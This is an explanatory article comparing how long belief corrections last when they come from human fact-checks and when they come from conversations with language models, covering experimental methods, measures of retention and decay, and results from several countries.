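# Do corrections by language models last as long as human fact-checks?

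## Fact-checks, chatbot corrections and the question of whether they last

A correction is a message telling someone that a claim is false and why. Fact-checking organisations publish corrections as articles and videos, which are the same for everyone. Since 2024, researchers have also tested corrections given in conversation by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which has learned from large amounts of text how to reply to whatever a person types. People who receive either kind of correction usually believe the false claim less than people who receive none. Researchers know much less about how long this effect lasts. The effect of human corrections often shrinks over the following weeks and months, but some experimenters report that the effect of a conversation with a model does not.

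### The human fact-check

A human fact-check is a correction that people research and write, usually at a fact-checking organisation. To sign the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) code, an organisation must be legally registered and regularly publish non-partisan reports on the accuracy of widely circulated claims and of statements by public figures and institutions, according to *The commitments of the Code of Principles*.

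In *Our Fact-Check Process* (2026), the West African organisation Dubawa describes how it checks claims. Its staff monitor the media and take requests from the public, including by WhatsApp. They ask whether evidence could settle a claim, whether the topic could sway public opinion, whether a public figure made the statement and whether an ordinary person would hear it and wonder if it was true. They usually don't check opinions or predictions. A researcher then contacts the person who made the claim, confirms the wording and collects evidence, preferring named sources to unnamed ones and independent sources to interested ones. Editors check the draft, a copy editor reads it again, and Dubawa publishes it with a verdict such as "true", "mostly false" or "misleading".

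Other organisations work in much the same order. Africa Check's writers also pin down the exact claim, ask the speaker for proof, consult experts and agree a verdict with an editor before publication, according to the development magazine D+C's summary of its manual. The British charity Full Fact says in *How we fact check* that it puts the claim and its conclusion at the top of each article, and that a second researcher reviews everything before publication. This takes time, and Full Fact says its team can go through only a tiny fraction of what newspapers and social media put out, so it picks the claims that look most significant.

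A fact-checker chooses a claim for its public importance and writes one text for all readers. That text may not address a particular reader's reason for believing the claim.

### The AI dialogue

In an AI dialogue, a language model responds to the particular reasons a person gives for a false belief. Later work followed the procedure in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In an online survey, the researchers asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and then the evidence that had first convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model from OpenAI, condensed each answer into a single sentence, which the participant rated from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). The researchers excluded anyone who gave a rating below 50 from their analysis, since that person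 had no belief to correct.

The survey software then randomly assigned about 60% of participants to discuss their theory with the model. The rest chatted with the same model about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. The researchers told everyone that they were talking to an AI. For the first group, they gave the model the participant's theory, reasons and rating, and instructed it to argue persuasively against the belief. It had no internet access and drew only on what it had learned in training. In each of three rounds, the model replied and the participant answered. The model's replies often ran to several hundred words, with lists and headings, and the exchange took 8.4 minutes on average. Afterwards each participant rated the same sentence again. In the first of their two main experiments, the researchers also asked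 participants to repeat the rating ten days and two months later.

The participant in such a study chooses the claim, which makes the dialogue far more personal than an article. At least one editor reviews a fact-check, but nobody reviews the model's replies before the participant reads them. A fact-checker also starts without a verdict and may conclude that the claim is true, whereas the researchers had instructed the model to argue against the belief before it had processed any of the evidence.

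A static message falls between an article and a conversation: it is a correction sent once, with no exchange. A person or a model may write it, and it may be tailored to the reader or identical for everyone. Static messages matter for any fair comparison because they let researchers change one feature at a time.

### How experiments measure a change in belief

Researchers test corrections with randomised experiments because people's answers can change after a correction for other reasons. Beliefs drift, news breaks, and some people answer the same question differently the second time. Researchers randomly assign participants to receive the correction or to join a control group, which receives nothing or something irrelevant, such as the chat about cats and dogs. With enough participants, the two groups are alike in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so a later difference in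 average belief must come from the correction or from luck.

Luck affects the results less as the groups get larger. Researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval with each result to show how much luck may still matter. This is a range around the measured difference, calculated by a method that would capture the true difference about 95% of the time if the study were repeated many times. If the range includes zero, researchers can't rule out that the correction had no effect.

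Some researchers measure belief on the 0–100 scale described above and others on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so a one-point drop means different things on the two. Researchers also differ in when they ask. Costello and colleagues took a rating both before and after the conversation, which makes the estimate of the effect more precise. Others ask only afterwards and compare the groups, because people who have just given an answer may stick to it.

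To measure whether a correction lasts, researchers need a follow-up survey, in which they contact the same people days or months later and ask both groups the question again. Some participants never reply. This loss, called attrition, can distort the result if those who drop out differ from those who stay. For instance, people annoyed by the correction may be less willing to come back.

Experiments of this kind also show corrections to people who might never have looked for them, so they measure what happens once a correction has reached someone. Outside the laboratory, most of these people would not see the correction. *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) reviews research which found that, in the weeks before the 2016 American election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

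### From backfire to fading

For years the chief worry about corrections was that they might make matters worse. That worry goes back to *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). The researchers gave students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news article in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war in words that could suggest that Saddam Hussein had possessed weapons of mass destruction. For some students, chosen at random, the article also reported the official finding that Iraq had no such stockpiles before the invasion. All the students then said how far they agreed that Iraq had held the weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived. Among conservatives, 32% of those who saw no correction agreed, compared with 64% of those who read one.

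Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect. They proposed that a reader who argues hard enough against unwelcome information may end up with more arguments for the old belief than before. They reasoned that simple distrust of the press would have led conservatives to ignore the correction, and could not easily explain why their beliefs moved in the wrong direction.

The backfire result was statistically significant, but it rested on 33 conservative students. A few months later the same researchers ran a second Iraq experiment with a simpler article and a simpler question, and this time the correction made conservatives more likely to accept that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Nyhan has since counted a backfire in two of the five experiments from that period and complained that journalists treated it as a general law of human nature. The original paper had claimed only that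 corrections can sometimes increase a false belief in the group most inclined to hold it.

Larger tests did not support a general backfire effect. Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, enrolled more than 10,100 people in five experiments on 52 issues. They chose polarised topics, where a backfire seemed most likely, and found none. Fact-checkers had heard about the research before it was published, as the journalism institute Poynter reported on a draft in November 2016. That draft covered 36 topics and found a backfire on only one, again the Iraqi weapons.

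A second version of the worry was that readers might forget the denial and remember the myth, since denying a myth normally means repeating it and people tend to take familiar statements for true ones. The best-known evidence was an unpublished study in which readers of a "myths vs. facts" flyer about the flu vaccine misremembered many of the myths as facts half an hour later. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, tested for this effect under conditions that should have favoured it. They picked claims that hardly anyone had heard before, labelled them "true" or "false" without explanation, and tested people after a week, when the memory of a correction has had time to weaken. Across three experiments with 1,718 participants, people who had seen only the corrections held no stronger misconceptions than people who had seen nothing.

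The risk of backfire is no longer a strong general objection to correcting people, but it remains a concern when the audience distrusts the messenger. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, found no backfire either immediately or after a week, but the evidence was mixed when they deliberately chose stories in which readers would doubt the correction itself. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a panel convened by the American Psychological Association (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025) calls such effects "fairly rare" and concludes that corrections generally reduce false beliefs without eliminating them, including in a fact-check experiment that covered Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

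Much of the research now suggests that many myths survive effective corrections because the effects fade. Nyhan gives the example of Barack Obama's birth certificate. After Obama released the long-form document in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had fallen back to its earlier level. Nyhan attributes such reversals partly to decay and partly to politicians and media outlets who keep repeating falsehoods that suit them. Van der Linden and colleagues call the decay "belief regression" and attribute it mainly to people forgetting the correction or forgetting that its source was credible. They therefore recommend repeating fact-checks. They also note that few researchers have measured the long-term effects of fact-checks, so there is less evidence that corrections fade than that they work.

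Against this background, the 2024 report on AI dialogues was a surprise. Conspiracy theories were considered the beliefs least open to evidence, because many psychologists held that they satisfy needs such as a sense of control or security. MIT Sloan's press release, *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), reported that the conversations had cut belief by about 20% and that the effect had not faded after two months. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues published corrected data with slightly smaller samples, and their summary still gives both figures. They think the conversations worked because believers in the same theory rely on different evidence, which a model can answer point by point but a prewritten rebuttal will often miss.

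### What "last as long" can mean

The control group in that experiment talked about cats, firefighters or health care, and nobody in it read a human fact-check. The result shows that a dialogue has more effect than an irrelevant chat, but not whether its effect is larger or lasts longer than that of a good article on the same claim. Anyone who says that chatbot corrections outlast human ones is answering three separate questions.

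An AI dialogue may simply have a larger initial effect than a human fact-check, where the initial effect is the difference in belief between corrected people and the control group just after the correction. In that case, more of the change could remain months later even if both effects fade at the same rate.

Another question is how quickly the effect fades. Researchers can measure the same difference again at a follow-up, which gives the remaining effect, and divide it by the initial effect to get the retention. These two measures can rank corrections differently. Suppose that a fact-check lowers belief by 6 points on the 0–100 scale and 5 points remain after two months, while a dialogue lowers it by 15 points and 9 remain. The dialogue has the larger remaining effect (9 points against 5), but the fact-check has the higher retention (83% against 60%). Someone deciding which to pay for would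 care mostly about the remaining effect, whereas a psychologist who wants to know whether conversation fixes a belief more firmly in memory would look at retention.

The last question is what would cause any difference in durability. A dialogue differs from a typical fact-check in who appears to be speaking, but also in its length, how much evidence it contains, whether it answers the reader's own reasons and whether the reader has to write anything back. The people differ too, since Costello and colleagues studied only participants who already held the belief, while a fact-check may reach many readers who never did. Any of these other differences could make one kind of correction last longer, even if artificial intelligence itself had no effect. If the content is responsible, a fact-checking organisation could get much of the benefit by writing fuller, better-targeted articles, perhaps with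 a model's help in drafting them. The choice between a chatbot and a human byline would matter in itself if the same words had different effects depending on who appeared to deliver them.

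## How to measure whether a correction lasts

Researchers need two groups and at least two dates to measure durability. If D(0) stands for the initial effect and D(t) for the remaining effect after t days, retention is

R(t) = D(t) / D(0)

Suppose one correction lowers belief by 12 points on the 0–100 scale and keeps 50% of its effect after 30 days, while another lowers it by 4 points and keeps 80%. The first correction still has the larger effect on day 30, at 6 points against 3.2, but retention helps predict what happens after the last survey. If the first effect kept halving every 30 days and the second kept losing a fifth, the second would be larger from about day 70.

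Retention alone can be misleading, because the ratio is unreliable when the correction's initial effect is small. If a correction lowers belief by 1 point and 0.8 points remain, retention is 80%. An error of half a point in each measurement, which is quite likely in a survey of a few hundred people, could put the figure anywhere from 20% to 260%.

### Half-lives and the shape of the curve

Some researchers go back to their participants after a week and others after two months, so their retention figures are not directly comparable. One remedy is to convert each figure into a half-life, the time an effect takes to shrink by half. If the effect loses the same proportion every day, a pattern known as exponential decay, the formula is

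half-life = t × ln 2 / ln(1/R(t))

where ln is the natural logarithm.

*Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* (Porter, Velez and Wood, 2023) provides an example. In the seven countries where the researchers ran a second survey, people who had just read a fact-check were 0.08 points more accurate on a four-point scale than people who had read nothing. About two weeks later the difference was 0.03 points, which the paper reports as 39% of the initial effect. The half-life is therefore 14 × 0.693 / 0.942, or about 10 days.

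The 39% does not apply to the same paper's headline effect of 0.16 points, which comes from all ten countries and a different comparison group. The remaining effect therefore cannot be calculated as 39% of 0.16, or about 0.06 points.

The 10-day half-life also depends on the assumption of exponential decay, which nobody can check with two measurements. An exponential curve through those two points would leave about 15% of the effect after four weeks, while a straight line would reach zero on day 23. The effect might also have dropped to 39% within a few days and stayed there. A third measurement would help distinguish these patterns. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) recommend three measurements in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* so that researchers can fit a forgetting curve.

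### How durability claims go wrong

Beliefs also change in people who never received a correction, so researchers need to measure the control group again at every follow-up. In one of the experiments on obscure claims by Ecker and colleagues, participants read false claims, and some of them then saw the same claims again with the word "FALSE" and a red cross. The researchers tested some people after a one-minute word puzzle and others after a week. In the immediate test, belief averaged 3.88 without the correction and 1.92 with it, an initial effect of 1.96 points. After a week the averages were 5.06 and 3.82, so 1.24 points, or 63% of the initial effect, remained. If the researchers had not tested uncorrected people after a week, they would have compared 3.82 with the earlier 3.88 and concluded that the correction had worn off completely.

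Prike and colleagues saw a similar rise after a week's delay. Participants relied more on the false explanation of an event, even if the researchers had never shown it to them. The researchers suggest that participants' memory of the news reports had faded, so they judged by what sounded plausible.

The choice of control group also matters. Ecker and colleagues had another group who had never seen the claims, whose belief averaged 4.29. Compared with this group, the same corrections had an effect of 2.37 points at first and 0.47 after a week, so retention was only 20%. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* explains that psychologists typically use both baselines, a group that sees the misinformation without a correction and a group that never sees it. People who receive a correction usually end up between the two. Psychologists call this the continued influence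 effect, because the misinformation still affects people's reasoning after a clear correction. When the aim is to correct a belief that people already hold, the right controls are people who hold the same belief and receive no correction.

#### Selected believers and low starting points

Recruiting only strong believers creates another problem, called regression to the mean. A person's rating on a given day depends partly on stable opinion and partly on chance, such as mood or a careless click. Many people who score high enough to enter a study will have done so partly by chance, and they will tend to score lower next time even without a correction.

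This drop can be large when each participant rates a single statement. Swire-Thompson and colleagues chose claims that people rated fairly consistently, but the correlation between two ratings of the same claim still ranged from 0.50 to 0.75. At a correlation of 0.6, people selected for scoring 20 points above the average would score only about 12 points above it the next time, so their belief would seem to have fallen by 8 points without any correction. Costello and colleagues selected participants this way by excluding ratings below 50, but they did the same in their control group, so the drop cancels out when they subtract one group from the other. The drop remains when someone compares the before-and-after change in a chatbot study with the change among ordinary readers of a fact-check.

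Those ordinary readers may pose the opposite problem, a floor effect, because a belief that starts low has little room to fall. In *Combatting rumors around the French election*, fact-checking articles lowered the average rating of false rumours from just above 4 to below 2 on a scale of 0 to 10. Even a perfect correction could have lowered it by less than two more points. Two corrections of unequal strength may both push belief to the bottom of the scale and appear equally effective at first. If the stronger one then shows higher retention, part of the reason may be that its larger initial effect could not show on the scale.

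#### Who comes back, and what they have been told

Attrition biases results most when it differs between groups. For example, 100 people might receive a correction, and their average belief might later return to the control group's 70 points, with 80 people giving a rating of 65 and 20 who resented the correction giving 90. If those 20 ignore the follow-up survey, the average among the rest is 65, and the correction still seems to lower belief by 5 points even though its average effect has disappeared.

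In the first experiment by Ecker and colleagues, about 74% of the people who had seen only the claims returned after a week, compared with about 83% of those who had seen fact-checks. Researchers can look for bias from dropout by comparing the groups' return rates and the starting beliefs of the people who returned. They should also recalculate the initial effect using only those people, so that the numerator and denominator of the retention ratio describe the same people.

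Showing every participant both corrected and uncorrected false claims removes much of the problem. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025) did this with news headlines, so anyone who dropped out left both conditions at once. The people who stay may still be unusually patient or interested, but they are the same people in both conditions. This design would be harder to use with AI dialogues, since each participant would need to bring several false beliefs and discuss only some of them.

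Debriefing can bias the result in the other direction. Researchers who show people false claims normally tell them at the end of the session which claims were false, and *Debriefing works* reports that this successfully retracts the misinformation. The control group has then been corrected too. Porter and colleagues gave a fact-check to everyone who had seen only misinformation, so at the follow-up they had to use participants who had seen nothing about the claim as their uncorrected group. They think this probably made their effect look smaller. A researcher who kept the original comparison would find that the groups had converged and might mistake this for the correction fading. Delaying the debriefing until the last survey would solve the problem, but it would leave people misinformed by the experiment for weeks. Experimenters who study beliefs that participants already hold, as Costello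 and colleagues did, face less of a dilemma because they have not introduced any false claims.

### When "no longer significant" does not mean "gone"

The remaining 0.03-point effect in the vaccine experiment had a p-value of 0.06. This means that if the fact-checks had no lasting effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time. The usual cut-off for statistical significance is 5%, so the result just misses it. A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about zero to about 0.06 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no remaining effect to one about three quarters of its initial size.

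After one week, corrected participants in the study by Ecker and colleagues were clearly more accurate than those who had seen the claims without any correction. They also believed the claims 0.47 points less than people who had never seen them. This second difference had a p-value of 0.024, but it missed the stricter cut-off that the researchers applied because they were making many comparisons. The researchers described the corrections as effective immediately but not after a delay, which a reader could easily misread as meaning that no effect remained after a week.

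Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that an effect has gone or become too small to matter. They first choose the smallest effect that would matter, ideally before collecting any data. Suppose they choose 2 points on the 0–100 scale. They then run two tests, one to rule out a remaining effect of 2 points or more and the other to rule out an effect of 2 points or more in the wrong direction. Both tests are passed at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and 2. If the follow-up difference is 0.5 points with an interval from −0.8 to 1.8, the researchers can conclude that no effect large enough to matter remains. If it is 1.5 points with an interval from −1.5 to 4.5, they cannot tell whether the effect lasted. Both results would be "not significant" in an ordinary significance test.

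The choice of threshold matters a good deal, because with a threshold of 10 points, most corrections would count as having no effect even on the day people read them.

Claims that an effect has *not* faded need the same scrutiny. Finding no significant decline between the first survey and the last may only mean that the study was too small to detect one. Convincing evidence of durability would rule out a decline of some stated size, such as a quarter of the initial effect. Similarly, a claim that one kind of correction outlasts another requires a test of the difference between them. Suppose a dialogue has 4 points left with an interval from 1 to 7, and an article has 3 points left with an interval from −0.5 to 6.5. Only the dialogue has a significant remaining effect, but the two results are nearly identical.

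### Why beliefs drift back

The simplest explanation for why belief in a corrected claim returns is that people forget the correction. If so, belief should return mainly in people who no longer remember that the claim was false, and anything that makes a correction more memorable should make it last longer. Memory can fade within days. In *You don't have to tell a story!*, researchers gave people fictional news reports containing corrections and tested them either after a minute or after two days. Those tested after a minute answered 81% of simple questions about the reports correctly, compared with 62% for those tested after two days, and the corrections had less effect on people's reasoning after the delay.

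Swire-Thompson and colleagues tested the link with memory directly. Their American participants rated 16 myths, such as the claim that mercury in vaccines can cause harm, and 410 of them read short corrections that cited reputable sources. They rated the myths again straight away and a month later, and each time they also said whether they remembered the researchers telling them that the claim was true or false. For each person the researchers calculated a belief regression index:

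b = (d − i) / (p − i)

Here p is the rating before the correction, i is the rating immediately afterwards, and d is the delayed rating. When b is 0, the whole change lasted, and when b is 1, belief returned to its original level. If beliefs in the control group hold steady, b is 1 minus retention.

After adjusting for measurement error, the researchers found that memory after a month accounted for 66% of the variation in this index between people. They also checked what people who still believed a myth remembered being told about it. The share of all ratings in which people believed a myth and wrongly remembered being told it was true rose from about 4% to 16%. The share in which people remembered the correction but still believed the myth stayed at about 6% or 7%. That share should have grown if the corrections had become less convincing over time.

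That is strong evidence for forgetting, but it is a correlation. People who can't remember what the researchers told them may guess from what they now believe, which would make memory and belief agree even if forgetting hadn't changed the belief. Wahlheim and colleagues went further by varying the format of the correction. Some corrections repeated the false headline with a label, some gave only the true version, and some showed the labelled false headline followed by the true one. People recognised the combined format best, and it also left them with the lowest belief after a week and after a month. Part of this advantage may come from viewing time, since the combined format was on screen for 16 seconds and the others for eight. When people recognised a correction at first but not after a month, their belief had returned to about its original level.

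People may also start believing a myth again because they encounter it again. The tendency to believe statements because they are familiar is called the illusory truth effect, and *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* describes it as robust across populations and types of content. If repeated exposure is the cause, corrections should fade fastest for claims that are still circulating and hardly at all for claims that nobody repeats.

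In *One Dose Is Not Enough*, Craig and Vijaykumar (2023) tested what happens when people see a myth again after it has been corrected. They showed 468 British adults World Health Organization infographics that debunked ten myths about COVID-19, and belief in the myths fell. The participants then read ten WhatsApp-style messages, five that presented a myth as fact and five that corrected a myth again. The benefit shrank for the repeated myths and held up for those corrected a second time. Because everything took place in one session, the experiment shows that repeating a myth can weaken a fresh correction, but not how much repetition contributes to fading over weeks. Re-exposure cannot be the only cause, because corrections also faded when Ecker and colleagues used claims so obscure that participants were unlikely to encounter them during the week.

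Follow-up surveys also re-expose people to the claim, because researchers have to repeat it to ask about it. In the one-week experiment by Wahlheim and colleagues, belief in the uncorrected false headlines rose slightly between the last two ratings. Surveying people often to track their belief over time may therefore change how that belief develops.

People may also still have the correction in memory but not think of it when they need it. In the French election study, readers wrote down about 16% of a fact-check's content when asked what they remembered, but they correctly answered 67% of multiple-choice questions about its details, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. If the correction is just hard to recall, it should work better when a question reminds people of it than when they have to apply it unprompted.

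Research on the continued influence effect supports this. In the standard task, people read statements about an event such as a warehouse fire. An early statement suggests a cause, such as carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one withdraws it. When researchers then ask what could have caused explosions during the fire, many people still mention the liquids. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, this happens even among people who demonstrably remember the correction.

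The experiment by Ecker and colleagues, which found 63% retention on direct ratings of belief, also included indirect questions. These required people to reason from the claims without seeing them restated. On the indirect questions, the correction's effect fell from 1.73 points to 0.53 in a week, a retention of 31%. The researchers suspect that seeing the claim again in a direct question helps people recall the correction. Most durability studies, including those of AI dialogues, rely on direct ratings, so they may overstate how much of a correction people would use in an ordinary conversation or at the chemist's.

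In one version of this account, a false claim can still feel familiar, and so seem true, long after people have forgotten the details of its correction. Familiarity also makes true claims seem true, so confirming a fact should have a more lasting effect than correcting a myth. *The role of familiarity in correcting inaccurate information* (2017) found this difference after one week but not after three. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found it after a month, but most of it disappeared when they compared myths and facts that had started equally far from the ends of the scale. Much of the earlier evidence for familiarity may therefore reflect unequal starting points.

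Researchers can separate these causes by asking people in a follow-up whether they remember the correction and whether they have come across the claim since. They can also remind a random half of the participants that an earlier session covered the topic, without repeating the verdict. If the reminded half then believes the claim less than the other half does, people still had the correction in memory and only needed a cue to recall it.

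If corrections fade mainly because people forget them, corrections made in chatbot dialogues should retain more of their effect, because someone who has spent eight minutes defending a belief and reading replies probably has more to remember than someone who has skimmed an article. If they fade mainly because people hear the claim again, retention will depend heavily on how often that happens, whoever made the correction. A two-month result on a decades-old conspiracy theory would then be no reason to expect the same for a rumour in the middle of an election campaign.

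## How long human fact-checks last, country by country

Showing that chatbot corrections outlast human fact-checks requires knowing how long the human ones last, and the published results seem to contradict each other. Some researchers still detected effects after two weeks, while others found nothing measurable after one week, or after five. Differences in how large the effects were at the start and how long each team waited before asking again explain much of the contradiction.

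### Two weeks later, in four countries and then in seven

The best evidence that fact-checks last comes from Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*. In September and October 2020 they ran simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom on 22 fact-checks, whose subjects included COVID-19, climate change and the economy. About 2,000 people took part in each country, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【跨國研究】事實查核有用!比假訊息更有說服力*, a Chinese-language account of the study. Some saw a false claim, some saw both a false claim and a fact-check, and a control group saw neither. Two claims went to people in all four countries, one that salt water kills the coronavirus and one about "global cooling", as the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics explained in *Is there something WEIRD about fact-checking?*

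In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale. When the researchers questioned the same people again more than two weeks later, most of the effects were still detectable, and they varied little from country to country.

Three fact-checking organisations that helped to start the project, Africa Check, Chequeado in Argentina and Full Fact, had a stake in that result. In *Fact checking works* (2021), Full Fact admits it was nervous about the outcome and says the partners had decided to write up the findings whatever they were. That commitment is a reasonable safeguard against burying a bad result.

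A bigger problem is that "most effects detectable" is a count of the fact-checks whose effects the researchers could still distinguish from zero, not a measure of how much of each effect remained. An effect of 0.59 points could shrink by 60%, to about 0.24 points, and still be fairly easy to detect in samples this large.

The following summer, Porter and Wood worked with Yamil Velez on the vaccine study that yielded the half-life of about 10 days calculated above. They surveyed 10,600 people in ten countries: the United States, France, Germany, Brazil, Mexico, Peru, Nigeria, South Africa, India and Indonesia. Each participant answered questions about three claims. Two were the same in every country, that the Gates Foundation would profit from COVID-19 vaccines and that mRNA vaccines alter human DNA. The third was a rumour from the participant's own country, such as the French one that vaccinated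 people are more contagious than unvaccinated people. All the corrections were real articles or videos by signatories of the IFCN code, translated where necessary. In the control group, 51% believed the Gates claim and 36% believed the DNA claim.

People who saw a vaccine fact-check after the false claim were 0.16 points more accurate, on a four-point scale, than people who saw only the false claim. The two studies used scales of different lengths, so their effects are easier to compare as percentages of the distance between the ends of each scale. The vaccine fact-checks improved accuracy by 5% of that distance, and the fact-checks in the four-country study improved it by at least 15%.

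The follow-up left out Nigeria, Peru and South Africa and started from an even smaller effect of 0.08 points. Two weeks later, 39% of that effect remained.

Porter and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to get vaccinated and found no effect of the fact-checks, even on the first day. They asked this only once, after the first claim, and had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average), so they could have missed a modest change in intentions. Even a lasting change in belief, though, might not change behaviour.

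### Panels in which the effect disappeared

In 2020 and early 2021, another research team repeatedly surveyed several thousand Americans and Britons. In the second survey, a randomly chosen half read four articles adapted from fact-checks, while the other half read four unrelated articles. The fact-checks dealt with claims that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, that antibiotics cure it, that China created the virus as a bioweapon, and that a group funded by Bill Gates had patented it.

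In the United States, readers of the fact-checks rated these claims 0.23 points less accurate on a four-point scale than the control group did. In Britain, the difference was 0.25 points. The researchers also reported these effects as relative reductions of 30% and 45%, which sound large partly because few people believed the claims to begin with. In Britain, 7% to 32% of people believed them, depending on the claim. By the next survey, roughly five weeks later in the United States and eight in Britain, the researchers could no longer detect an effect in either country.

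They also checked how large an effect they might have missed. In the United States they could rule out a remaining effect larger than 0.055 points, about 24% of the initial one. In Britain the interval ran from 0.006 to 0.087 points, with the upper limit at about 35% of the initial effect, so those data lean towards a small remaining effect rather than none.

In the third survey, the researchers again chose half of the participants at random to read the same fact-checks, so some people read them twice. The second reading helped because it lowered belief again after the first effect had worn off. But it worked no better than a first reading, and the researchers did not find that the effects accumulated. When they questioned the Americans again seven months later, they found no consistent effect of either reading.

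A reminder may do more if it arrives while people still remember something of the fact-check. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Extend the power of a fact-check with accuracy prompts* summarises two experiments with nearly 7,000 American adults, published in the *Journal of Communication*. In the first, participants read PolitiFact's verdicts on claims about politicians such as Adam Schiff and Nikki Haley, and rated the claims immediately and two weeks later. The second used fact-checks of claims that Donald Trump supposedly planned to cut Medicare and that Kamala Harris supposedly wanted to defund the police. Some participants then received messages that asked them to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate but did not repeat the fact-check.

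Without reminders, the effects weakened after about five to seven days. People who received reminders were more likely to remember the correction for up to two weeks, which fits the idea that many people still have a correction in memory and only need a cue to recall it. That idea would also explain why a second article five or eight weeks later added nothing, since by then people may have had little left to recall.

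The effects of fact-checks disappeared fastest in an experiment by Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), reported in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. They showed people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips for spotting unreliable news, or news coverage of misinformation. One kind of fact-check focused on the politician who had made a claim, and the other on the claim itself. In the United States, these fact-checks lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 and 0.37 points on a four-point scale. When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, every effect had disappeared.

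### How far the results really disagree

The table below lists these results. The last column gives the share of each initial effect that would remain if all fact-checks lost half their effect every 10 days, as in the ten-country study.

| Study | Follow-up after | Initial effect, as a share of the scale | What the researchers found at follow-up | Share left with a 10-day half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
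| Hoes and colleagues, United States | 1 week | 12% | No effect | 62% |
| Porter and colleagues, seven countries | 2 weeks | 3% | 39% of the initial effect (p = 0.06) | 38% |
| Porter and Wood, four countries | Over 2 weeks | At least 15% | Most effects detectable | Under 38% |
| Pandemic panel, United States | About 5 weeks | 8% | No detectable effect; at most 24% left | 9% |
| Pandemic panel, Britain | About 8 weeks | 8% | No detectable effect; at most 35% left | 2% |

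Four of the five rows are compatible with that single rate of decay. If a third of the effect remains after two weeks, researchers will probably detect it when the initial effect was large, but may miss it when the initial effect was very small, even with thousands of participants. In the American panel, 9% of the initial effect would remain after five weeks, or 0.02 points, which the survey had little chance of detecting. Researchers who concluded that fact-checks last or that they fade may therefore have been observing the same rate of decay.

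The American result from Hoes and colleagues does not fit a half-life of 10 days, which would have left an effect of about 0.22 points after a week. The follow-up was nearly as large as the original study and would normally have detected that. Participants may not have taken in much of the posts. More than a third failed a check on whether they had noticed the particular emphasis of what they saw, and people who skim two posts have less to remember than people who read four articles.

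Topic and competing news explain less than one might expect. The team behind the pandemic panels suspected that the volume of COVID-19 news had overwhelmed their corrections. But Porter and Wood ran their study in autumn 2020, between the American and British fact-checks, and some of their own fact-checks concerned the pandemic. The effects of their other fact-checks may have lasted longer and raised the overall result. However, Hoes and colleagues measured belief in statements they had invented, which participants were unlikely to see in the news during the following week, and the effects still vanished.

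Heavy news coverage can even help a correction. In *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States, France and South Africa about posts on the 2024 Paris Olympics, just before the Games and again about three weeks later. In the first survey, each participant rated three of six false claims and then read fact-checks of them. Only two of the six fact-checks had a detectable lasting effect. The larger effect was for a claim about a supposed COVID-19 vaccine requirement, and few subjects had received more coverage. The researchers suggest that years of public health messages may have reinforced this correction. If so, whether the news repeats the myth or the correction matters more than how much news people see.

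The choice of comparison group makes fading look faster in some studies than in others. Across all six Olympic claims, people rated the fact-checked ones only 0.07 points more inaccurate, on a six-point scale, than claims they were seeing for the first time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But unseen claims are the stricter of the two baselines described earlier, because the fact-checked claims were already familiar, and familiarity makes claims easier to believe. Porter and colleagues had to use this baseline too.

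### Confirming true claims, and casting doubt on them

Fact-checkers also confirm true claims, and a person who doubts everything is no better informed than one who believes everything. Researchers therefore measure discernment, or how well people's beliefs separate true claims from false ones, which requires asking about both.

Wack and colleagues told participants that true posts about the Olympics were true. Participants rated statements from 1 ("very accurate") to 6 ("very inaccurate"). They gave the true statements an average of 3.13 before reading that they were true. Three weeks later, they gave those statements 2.20 and new true statements 3.40. That gap of 1.20 points is much larger than the 0.07 points for false claims. Unequal starting points don't seem to explain the difference, since the true statements began about as far from the correct end of the scale as the new false ones.

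The researchers credit the fact-checks rather than familiarity, because the gap between confirmed and new statements was larger than the change in people's own ratings. That argument is not conclusive, because nobody in the experiment read the true statements without a confirmation, so the confirmed statements were also the only familiar ones. Suppose a fact-check moves people by the same amount whether it confirms or corrects, and familiarity makes any statement seem truer. Familiarity then adds to the effect on true statements and subtracts from the effect on false ones. Gaps of 1.20 points for true statements and 0.07 for false ones would imply about 0.64 points for the fact-check and 0.57 for familiarity. The statements differed, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show how a lasting correction could be almost invisible in the results for false claims.

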